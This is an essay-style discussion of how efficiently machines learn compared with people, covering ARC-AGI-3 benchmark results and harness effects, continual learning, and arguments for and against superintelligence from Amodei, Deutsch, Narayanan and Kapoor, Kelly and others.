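Machines are worse than people at learning, judging by how many words they need. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of 15. Developers now train large language models on something like ten trillion words, about 90,000 times as many. Sutskever says that a 15-year-old knows much less than such a model but somehow knows it "much more deeply", and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

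The ratio exaggerates the difference somewhat. Much of the model's extra reading teaches it things the child doesn't learn, such as law, medicine and dozens of languages. The child also gets a great deal of information that isn't in words, from looking at things, picking them up and dropping them.

Video games allow a cleaner comparison because the person and the machine can play the same game. In 2015 DeepMind's Atari-playing program practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the human tester it competed with had about two hours. By 2021 EfficientZero could match typical human scores on most of a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. So better algorithms can close a large gap in learning speed, at least on simple games.

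An objection to all such comparisons is that children start with nervous systems that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Perhaps that evolution was the human form of pre-training, in which case it's unfair to count only the words a child hears.

Sutskever accepts part of this. He thinks evolution has given people much of what they need for vision, hearing and movement. He believes that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. A teenager's ten hours of driving practice therefore build on a visual system that was good long before the first lesson. But none of our distant ancestors had to do algebra or write software. Sutskever argues that since people learn these well too, they probably just have a better way of learning.

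That last step is open to question, because new skills can draw on abilities that evolved for other purposes. Chollet describes a puzzle about finding the shortest route through a set of points on a map. People solve it quickly and almost perfectly when there are few points. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a programmer could write. Both tasks are equally new in evolutionary terms, but only the first resembles finding your way around. Mathematics may likewise depend on what our ancestors knew about space and quantity.

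Chollet gives a stronger reply to the objection in a footnote. He notes that evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for long periods, so people can't have inherited much specifically human knowledge. The size of the genome also limits how much they could inherit. It has about 3 billion letters of up to two bits each, or some 750 megabytes, while ten trillion words take up roughly 80,000 times as much space. Whatever evolution gave us must be compact, and is probably a few basic assumptions together with a good way of learning.

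A good way of learning is what Sutskever says machines lack, so the objection may explain where human efficiency came from, but it doesn't make people any less efficient. The objection matters more for predicting when machines will catch up. The result of evolution fits in a small file, but the search that produced it was enormous, and AI researchers might need a long search of their own. Sutskever thinks the existence of people proves that such a learner is possible. He adds that biological neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make such a learner harder to build.

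### Learning something new on the spot

A trained model has priors too, namely everything in its weights. It seems fairer to compare it with an adult than with a newborn, and to test both on something neither has seen.

Chollet designed a series of puzzles for this purpose, called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that people take about 30 seconds over a typical puzzle in the first version and about five minutes in the second. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the first version's puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the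 second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The models may have practised on similar puzzles, so those scores don't necessarily show that they now learn from a few examples about as well as people do. Developers can generate millions of such puzzles and train models on the lines of reasoning that lead to correct answers. *ARC-AGI-3* reports some evidence of such practice. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 the grids as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still used the correct colour names.

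The third version, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a board of 64 × 64 coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a square. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning, and the games use no letters, arrows or other familiar symbols. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

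The foundation expected the scoring to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn, as it wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). It counts the actions a player takes on first meeting the game, including any they waste while working out the rules. For each level that a system completes,

score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that takes twice as many actions as the human keeps only 25% of the credit. One that takes ten times as many keeps 1%. The score squares the ratio of human actions to system actions, which penalizes systems that try everything. The foundation also limits the bonus for beating the human and gives later levels more weight.

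The "human" in this formula is the median player among those who finished the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true in the sense that somebody solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

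The foundation first used a stricter standard, the second-best of the ten players. By that standard, the best model at launch scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the revised standard, the best launch score became 0.50%. The later scores below come from the private games the foundation uses to test commercial models. Alberto gives the scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

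| System | How it kept track of the game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, March 2026) | Standard harness | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard harness | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard harness | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Standard harness | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

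The launch scores mean that the models failed almost completely. The foundation stops a system after about five times as many actions as the human used, so any level the system completes earns a score of at least roughly 4%. A system with a total of 0.50% therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight.

### What the two Astra scores mean

A *harness* is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game. Astra's two scores come from the same model and the same games, with different harnesses.

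OpenAI had investigated the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on these games than its other abilities suggested. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. It kept the past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing only a sixth as much text.

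The same change explains most of the gap for Astra, and it helped more than having the model think longer before each move. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with the effort set to "none", but with the standard harness it scored 62.7% at maximum effort.

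TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because the two had different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The warning is correct, but the headline goes too far, because OpenAI's harness gives the model no information about the games and only keeps it from losing what it has found out for itself.

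Other harnesses supply outside help. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few of the public games, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rejects any harness made for the benchmark and accepts general settings that every customer can use. On that view, 62.7% is the better number for comparing Astra with its rivals, while 99.9% better indicates what Astra can learn within one game.

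With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Models tend either to completely misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. Astra also wrote its own compact notation for the rules and objects in each game, which looks like an example of finding a useful representation. In OpenAI's launch announcement, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt singled out how efficiently Astra learns new environments.

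This is the best evidence so far against the claim that machines always need more practice than people. Sutskever made his claim ten months earlier, when no model could play these games. The result's most important limit is that the score counts only what happens during the game, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games were in Astra's training.

There is some reason to suspect that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, was trained on similar games. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit a model that has trained on the genre, although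 his test can't show how Anthropic trained it. Knowing whether the same applies to Astra would require a similar test.

The score also doesn't count how much a model reasons between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 per attempt before bonuses. In Chollet's terms, Astra used experience efficiently, but it needed a great deal of computing to do so. That would be a good tradeoff for a scientist who can run only a few experiments but has a large computer.

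It is also unclear how much the games test learning and how much they test perception. The foundation says that reading the board was never the obstacle, since models with the Duke harness could play some games well. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues the opposite, that perception, not planning, determines the scores. A model receives the board as thousands of numbers, while a person sees shapes at a glance. If the paper is right, part of the rise in scores since March came from models getting better at perceiving the board.

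ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which few jobs do.

### Learning that lasts

Astra learns while playing a game, but it loses what it learned when the game ends unless somebody saves the notes. Without those notes, playing fifty games doesn't make it any better at the fifty-first.

*Continual learning* means learning during use and retaining what is learned. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers the phrase absurd because all learning ought to be continual. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview with Sutton and his former student, who co-founded the company Oak Lab with him, Sutton complains that developers put knowledge into a language model and then expect expertise from it, even though its "weights never change" as it works.

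One argument for this view rests on the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. No system can know in advance everything it will need, and what it does know will be a rough approximation, so it has to keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. An assistant, for example, has to find out what its own user wants, which it can't learn from general reading.

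Many developers hope to get around the shortage of human text by generating artificial data. Sutton calls this "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as bats do. To produce useful artificial data for it, engineers would first have to understand the problem themselves, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need the engineers. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation, and that this seems to work. Javed replied that large teams of engineers have to keep correcting those simulations against the real world, and asked why the car shouldn't do that itself. He accepts simulators as long as the learner builds its own and can correct it.

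Sutskever and Sutton both want a system that learns on the job, but they stress different parts of the problem. Learning from few examples is a separate ability from retaining what was learned. A system could update its weights continually and still need a million examples to learn each new task, or it could pick up a new game in a few dozen moves, as Astra does, and keep none of it. Patel makes the same distinction when he asks separately why models need so much data and why they are so hard to teach. A researcher can mentor a student by talking and showing them code, without designing a graded exercise for each lesson.

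The main technical obstacle to lasting learning is *catastrophic forgetting*. A model uses the same weights for many skills, so adjusting them for a new skill may ruin an old one. The same problem arises when developers merge copies that have learned different jobs. Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from his continual backprop algorithm. He and Javed aim to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton described this goal in an interview with investors, during which he mentions that he had talked to them about investing that day.

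For now, commercial assistants use substitutes, such as saving facts about a user, summarising long conversations and writing notes. In one experiment with ARC Prize, Astra could also run its own code. It built a small library of tools for a maze game, adding programs as it met guards and moving patrols. If a developer saved such a library, every later copy could use it from the start, without any change to the weights. This may help a lot in programming, where the result of learning is often code. It would help less with judgement that people find hard to write down.

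Changing a model's weights during use is possible on a small scale. In the 2024 ARC competition, the leading entries briefly trained their models on the few examples in each puzzle before answering, and reached 53.5% on the private set. These were short adjustments for one kind of puzzle, whereas a worker has to build up skills over months without losing the earlier ones.

ARC-AGI-3 scores every game as a first encounter, so it can't test whether a system retains what it learns and builds on it. Testing the kind of learner Sutskever compares to a 15-year-old would require a year-long exam in which each job draws on the ones before it, and the examiner checks at the end that the system can still do the first job.

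## The view that many fast human-level minds are enough

A machine that ran a million copies of one excellent researcher, each much faster than a person, might transform science even if it didn't have better ideas than the best people or learn from fewer examples. Some people think that today's models, which combine human-like reasoning with a computer's memory, are already superintelligent. Others think that no kind of thinking higher than ours exists.

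### A country of geniuses

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each member would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment, and could work alone on a task for weeks.

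The computers that trained this model could run millions of copies of it. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or together, and some groups might get extra training for particular jobs. Amodei gives the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), and Fortune (2026) reports that he now pictures a country of 50 million Nobel winners.

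A million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people. Each copy would finish a 40-hour week of work in four hours at the slowest speed and 24 minutes at the fastest.

Even one copy would exceed human level in range, because nobody alive is at Nobel level in biology, mathematics and engineering at once. But Amodei doesn't assume that any copy could have an idea no human could have. In Bostrom's terms, most of the country's advantage comes from speed and numbers.

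The forum post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* argues that Amodei isn't thinking of minds so far beyond ours that they could quickly get around obstacles that look fundamental to us. Some commenters replied that a country of geniuses already fits Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which seems right. The more interesting disagreement is about how much a better kind of mind would add. One commenter quotes an interview in which Amodei doubts that a "Machine God" would do much better than 100 million geniuses at some problems in biology, because at some point you just have to try things. But he thinks games such as chess and Go leave room for far more intelligence.

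Amodei still thinks that extra talent would be worth a great deal. He estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries account for more than half of its progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers, and he gives several reasons:

- The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck.
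- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- Successful projects are often small and cheap, so money doesn't seem to be what was missing.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at the same time.

The evidence from repeated success is weaker than it looks, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets better funding, better students and a better chance of making the next. The CRISPR delay also had more than one cause. Biologists saw the repeated sequences in the 1980s but didn't match the DNA between them to known viruses until 2005, because they first needed databases with enough viral DNA. They spent some of those 25 years waiting for data. They probably spent the rest waiting for somebody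 to have the right idea, and a larger number of clever people would have shortened that wait.

### Human-like reasoning with a computer's memory

The economist Noah Smith thinks we already have superintelligence and don't need to wait for Amodei's country. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, published on Noahpinion in March 2026, he points out that computers had far better memories than people and calculated far faster long before language models existed. Nobody called them intelligent, because they couldn't handle language or concepts. Smith says language models now handle both roughly as well as people and still have all the old advantages of a computer. A model can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and extract many of its main conclusions. It can also be an expert in every subject at once, and it doesn't need to sleep.

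Smith admits that models do some things worse than people. But chimpanzees have better working memories than we do and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart, and nobody concludes from this that humans aren't intelligent.

There's good reason to think that memory could partly substitute for insight. Suppose a useful idea comes from combining two published results that nobody has yet put together. A researcher who has read 1,000 papers can draw on about 500,000 pairs, whereas a model trained on a million papers can draw on about 500 billion. Even if the model were no better than the researcher at recognizing that two results belong together, it would have a million times as many chances. It would still have to identify which pairs matter, though, and a model doesn't necessarily recall a paper from its training when that paper is relevant.

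If "superintelligence" means far exceeding the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, Smith has shown only that models far exceed them in some of it. He says himself that AI is only human-equivalent on certain benchmarks, and he suspects that it may never get much better than people at judgement and intuition. The mind he describes has superhuman abilities and could be extremely useful without being superintelligent in the usual sense.

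In a later 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith considers why AI can now solve famous mathematical problems while daily life remains much the same. He allows that being cleverer may bring diminishing returns, but he thinks machines could bring large gains even if they never get much cleverer than a person. One gain comes from copying, because a company can add artificial minds by building another data centre, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate.

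Another comes from knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how the company makes them, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. An AI system that received recordings from every worker and machine in a factory might combine such tricks and suggest improvements much faster than people can.

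Smith's most speculative suggestion is that there are "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for any person to grasp or explain but regular enough for a machine to use. His example is human language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws that would let a computer produce natural conversation, and then language models learned to do it even though nobody could state the laws. He wonders whether economics or turbulence might be similar, but he has no example from either.

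Smith attributes this last gain to working memory, not raw intelligence. But a mind that could find patterns too large for any human to see would be close to what Bostrom means by a better kind of thinking.

### Deutsch's argument that people can explain anything

Deutsch wouldn't accept that there are laws of nature that machines can understand and people can't. He set out his reasons in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, and defended them when Patel, in *David Deutsch*, interviewed him. The argument goes roughly like this:

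1. A human brain can run any program that any computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
2. People can add speed and memory from outside, as they have long done with pencil and paper and now do with computers.
3. Special circuitry doesn't change this. If some mind had a part devoted to mathematical insight, that part would only be computing signals, and an artificial device could compute the same signals for us.
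4. The world is explicable. Deutsch says that believing in things only superhumans could explain is no better than believing in the supernatural.
5. The ability to create explanations comes all at once. A mind that has it can, in principle, reach any explanation there is.

It follows that a machine could exceed people only in speed and memory, and people could then add more of both.

Deutsch distinguishes computing something from understanding it, as a commenter in the thread correctly points out. The commenter was replying to someone who objected that with an endless notebook he could calculate a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, and still not understand the result. Given this distinction, the fact that brains can run any program doesn't show that they can understand everything. Deutsch needs the last two premises to reach that conclusion.

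His defence of those premises is philosophical. He told Patel that no experiment could prove them wrong, but that anyone who says a problem is beyond us should explain why. That is a fair demand, and it works well against vague appeals to mystery. But an explanation could involve nothing supernatural and still be too big for a human mind, because it might have a million parts that make sense only together.

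### From unlimited time to what people can do

"Enough time and memory" can mean enormous amounts of both. Suppose a machine works on a problem for one hour at a quadrillion (10¹⁵) steps a second. A clerk doing the same calculation by hand at one step a second would need about 114 billion years, or eight times the age of the universe. If the program also used a trillion stored numbers, writing them down at a thousand per sheet would take a stack of paper about 100 kilometres high.

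Deutsch concedes this kind of limit. He gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and says there are many such problems we couldn't solve in the age of the universe.

Deutsch would probably answer the clerk that people don't have to use paper. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to think just as fast ourselves. Patel doubted that anybody could expand a brain so easily. Deutsch is right about plain calculation, because the clerk can give the job to a computer and have the answer in an hour. Understanding the answer is harder to hand over, because the computer's extra memory would have to become part of the person's own thinking, and nobody can do that today.

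A commenter in the thread on universal explainers uses his own childhood to illustrate the difficulty. In kindergarten he could have learned to follow the rules for combining "true" and "false" that computer circuits use. But he wouldn't have known why he was following them, and if he had forgotten a rule he couldn't have worked it out again. He accepts that a future version of himself, whose brain had grown gradually through added hardware, might understand anything, but he doesn't think this future self could come back and explain it to him.

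So even if every premise is true, the conclusion covers only what people and their augmented descendants could eventually understand. A researcher with an ordinary brain could still be very far behind a machine. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's view to saying that all computers are equally capable because each can in principle run the same programs.

Deutsch's remarks about apes suggest another problem. He guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron. If he is right, apes mostly lack the right software. If software alone can make that much difference, a machine might have better software than ours. Deutsch would reply that there is no higher level to reach once a mind can create explanations, but in his book he assumes this tentatively and says that other levels are conceivable.

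Even without a higher level, two minds with the same range could differ enormously in how soon they find a given explanation. If one needs a trillion guesses and the other needs ten, most people would call the difference insight. Deutsch can call it speed, but it isn't the kind of speed that comes from a faster processor.

### What more researchers buy

Amodei's country would add millions of researchers to science, and science has already been adding researchers for a long time. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied what the additions achieved. They treat growth as the product of two numbers:

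growth rate = number of effective researchers × research productivity

If the number of researchers rises and growth stays the same, each researcher must be contributing less. The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for half a century. They found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each contributes less than an eighteenth as much. They found declines in every industry, product and firm they looked at. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study that used the same method outside the United States and found the same thing.

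These figures allow a rough estimate of what a sudden increase in researchers would achieve. If there were about 22 doublings while the effort grew 18-fold, each doubling took about 14% more work than the one before. Suppose that this continues, and that somebody multiplies the research effort for a single year:

| Research effort | Doublings in that year | Years of progress at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
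| Today's | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 times | 4 | 8 |
| 100 times | 16 | 32 |
| 1,000 times | 33 | 65 |
| 10,000 times | 50 | 100 |

The first tenfold increase in effort gives nearly ten times the progress, but later ones give much less. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 times today's effort adds only about 35 years of progress. The table isn't a forecast for chips, which could not become billions of times denser, and it assumes that researchers never have to wait for a factory or an experiment. It does show that a country of geniuses could be very valuable even while ideas keep getting harder to find, and why 1,000 times as many researchers wouldn't give 1,000 times the progress.

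Not everyone agrees that ideas are getting harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, responding to an early version of Bloom and colleagues' paper that gave the increase in researchers as 25-fold, describes treating steady doubling as normal as odd. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as much density as the first. If 25 times as many researchers achieved that, each of them added over a million times as much. Research productivity has therefore fallen sharply if measured by percentage growth in density, but risen enormously if measured by transistors added. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the paper alongside other evidence and mostly agrees with Bloom and colleagues.

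### Easier discoveries first, or badly organised science

The obvious explanation for falling productivity is that scientists make the easier discoveries first. A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first paper, which led to a Nobel Prize, reported fairly simple measurements on a piece of graphene with a few wires attached. Within several years, a publishable experiment required stacking graphene, boron nitride and more graphene without letting the graphene layers touch, wiring the stack in exact places, and then destroying the material underneath. The physicist had done one of the simple experiments himself and could never do one that simple again.

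Another commenter blames the way science is organised. He compared four lists of important advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, so the extra scientists seemed to add nothing. He thinks the problem is attention, because researchers can read only so many papers and mostly read those that others already cite. Deutsch also blames academic culture. He told Patel that people would have invented quantum computers in the 1930s if not for a kind of hardening in theoretical physics from the 1920s on.

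The count of advances is probably misleading, because people who list the greatest discoveries of each century tend to name a similar number every time, however much science was done. The physicist who worked on graphene asks whether we'd keep today's pace of discovery if we cut science back to its size in the 1700s, which seems very unlikely. Academic culture also can't easily explain the figures on chips, because companies do much of that research and have strong reasons to notice a good idea. Poor organisation may still explain some of the decline in other fields. As one participant in the discussion says, each explanation fits the known facts, and nobody there had data that would distinguish between them.

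The cause affects how much a country of AI researchers could achieve. If the easy discoveries are gone, the copies will face the same increasingly hard problems as everybody else. If the trouble is that nobody can read everything, machines that can read a whole literature in minutes should do much better. But they would also write much more. If a million copies each wrote one paper a day, each would have about a million new papers to read daily, so they too would need some way of deciding what to ignore.

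### When numbers can't replace a good idea

Having many minds helps most when a job divides into parts that can be done at the same time. The proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, required a computer to check a very large number of cases, and a thousand computers could have split them. Testing thousands of possible drugs on cells can be divided in the same way. So can the work on Amodei's list of independent discoveries in biology, since a team working on microscopes doesn't have to wait for a team working on vaccines.

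Other work has to happen in order. A mathematician may not know which lemma to try next until the last one fails, and an engineer may need the results from one prototype before designing another. If a share *s* of a project has to happen in sequence, *N* equally good researchers can speed it up by at most

speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

When a tenth of the work is sequential, ten researchers finish about 5 times as fast as one and a thousand finish 9.9 times as fast, but adding more can never make them 10 times as fast. So it matters that Amodei specifies speed as well as numbers. If every copy also thinks 50 times as fast as a person, the limit rises from 10 to 500, as long as the sequential part is thinking and not waiting for cells to grow.

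*Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind can do anything at least as well as a comparable group. Groups benefit from members who know different things and approach problems differently, but one fast mind could try those approaches in turn.

People who think superintelligence requires better thinking have a stronger objection, which is that a great many weaker minds may never find the one idea that matters. Bostrom's office building full of hack writers is an example, and so is any long search that only a better representation can shorten. If each mind has an independent chance *p* of finding the idea, the chance that at least one of *N* minds finds it is

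1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each of a million minds has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, at least one will succeed about 63% of the time. If each has a one-in-a-trillion chance, they will almost certainly all fail. If the chance is zero, adding more minds doesn't help.

Amodei's geniuses aren't hack writers, and people have found some very deep ideas, so *p* can't be hopelessly small for every idea. CRISPR looks like a case where a million more good minds would have helped. We can't tell whether an idea is one-in-a-million or one-in-a-trillion until somebody finds it.

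The formula also assumes that the minds make independent attempts, which copies of a single model might not do. The copies have all learned from the same text and lack the differences in education, interests and stubbornness found among a million people, so they may all overlook the same thing. In the worst case, a million attempts would achieve little more than one. Giving groups of copies different extra training, as Amodei suggests, would help to the extent that it changed how they think as well as what they know.

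## The view that the best humans are already near the ceiling

Deeper insight, faster learning and greater numbers would achieve little if the best humans already did most tasks about as well as anyone could. Some writers come close to this view. They accept that machines will keep improving, but see little room to outperform a trained person with good tools in most real tasks.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions

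The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say people owe their power over the world more to technology than to their brains. Our biology has hardly changed since prehistoric times, yet we can now alter the climate, so in a sense we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. We also keep absorbing new tools, including AI, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

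They do think that human abilities have limits, notably speed. In their view, speed explains why machines are so much better than people at chess, and why a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. But most work doesn't require fast reactions or long calculations. When it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in control of the rest.

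In many other tasks, they say, chance makes some error unavoidable, and people are already close to the minimum. They make two specific predictions:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They apply this particularly to teams of humans, and especially to teams with simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

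Both predictions are narrower than they may sound. The first doesn't cover the weather or next month's oil price, and the second doesn't cover changing people's opinions when they lose nothing by changing them. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or probability estimates that are systematically too high or too low. They deserve credit for making predictions that could fail, but this allowance makes it harder to tell whether one has failed.

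### Minds that don't fit on one scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly has a different objection to superintelligence. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which most people could not do, but it does badly at nearly everything else we care about.

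Kelly expects machines to exceed us in many abilities, but doesn't expect any one machine to exceed us in all of them, because every design involves trade-offs. Different machines can outrun people, lift more and cut more precisely, but no single machine can do everything an average human body can.

Kelly is probably right that intelligence has no single scale, but we can sometimes compare minds without one. If a machine scores 9, 8 and 7 on three abilities and a person scores 4, 5 and 6, the machine has the higher average however much weight you give to each ability. The weights can change the ranking only if each of them scores higher on at least one ability. A superintelligence, as usually defined, would score higher than people on almost every ability, so the word can have a clear meaning even if intelligence has many dimensions.

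Kelly's argument therefore depends on the trade-offs, which are more severe for physical machines than for software. A crane can't also be light enough to move fast, but one computer can store a chess program and a translation program without making either worse. Limited memory and training time force some compromises on a single model, but Kelly doesn't show that these would keep it below human level at anything important.

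Kelly also asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence isn't us. He argues that reason presumably has a limit because physical quantities such as speed do. But a limit can be far above what humans reach, as the speed of light is about 200 million times walking speed. And if humans are only the first generally intelligent design that evolution found, it would be a remarkable coincidence for us to be the best possible one too. His separate point, that experiments take time however clever the experimenter, doesn't depend on where the limit lies.

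The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel also reject the single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). In their view, general intelligence depends on how many different goals a system can reach by using information, and in how many different environments. Any formula that turned this into one number would be arbitrary. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, just as plausible, might give it a very different score.

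They expect AI to have *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. Even within one area, it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. In the board game Go, for example, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games in 2023 against a program that was normally far too strong for any professional. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board, a threat that most human players would have noticed in time.

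Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that such a mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. A high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has broad abilities either, because IQ scores go along with broader abilities only in humans, if at all. This doesn't imply that humans are near a ceiling, but it does suggest that machines may overtake us one task at a time, perhaps without clearly becoming superintelligent at any one moment. The ceiling view therefore needs testing task by task.

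### A ceiling set by chance

Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of unavoidable error is easiest to see in forecasting. A common way to score a forecast is by its squared error. You count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the forecast, and square the result. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, then

expected error = *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

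The last term measures how wrong the forecaster is, and it is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for everyone. For an event with a true probability of 70%, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so no forecaster, however intelligent, can expect an error below 0.21. A forecaster who is certain the event will happen can expect an error of 0.30, one who says 50% can expect 0.25, and one who says 60% can expect 0.22, which is only 0.01 above the minimum.

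The weakness of this argument is that the "true probability" depends on what a forecaster could find out. Suppose careful reading of public records would split these 70% events into two equal groups, one with a probability of 95% and the other 45%. The lowest expected error would then be the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.15. Better research or a deeper idea would have lowered the seemingly fixed minimum by 30%.

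Physics seems to limit how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit at about 15 days, after which chaos in the atmosphere makes forecasts random. Nobody knows the limit for elections. The article also describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which *superforecasters*, the people with the best forecasting records, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of the limit, and the superforecasters may be too.

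Chance also hides small differences in skill. A forecaster who correctly says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per event on the Brier score, and the 60% forecast scores better whenever the event doesn't happen. The average lead would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, after about 340 such independent events.

### How far above us the machines are at chess and Go

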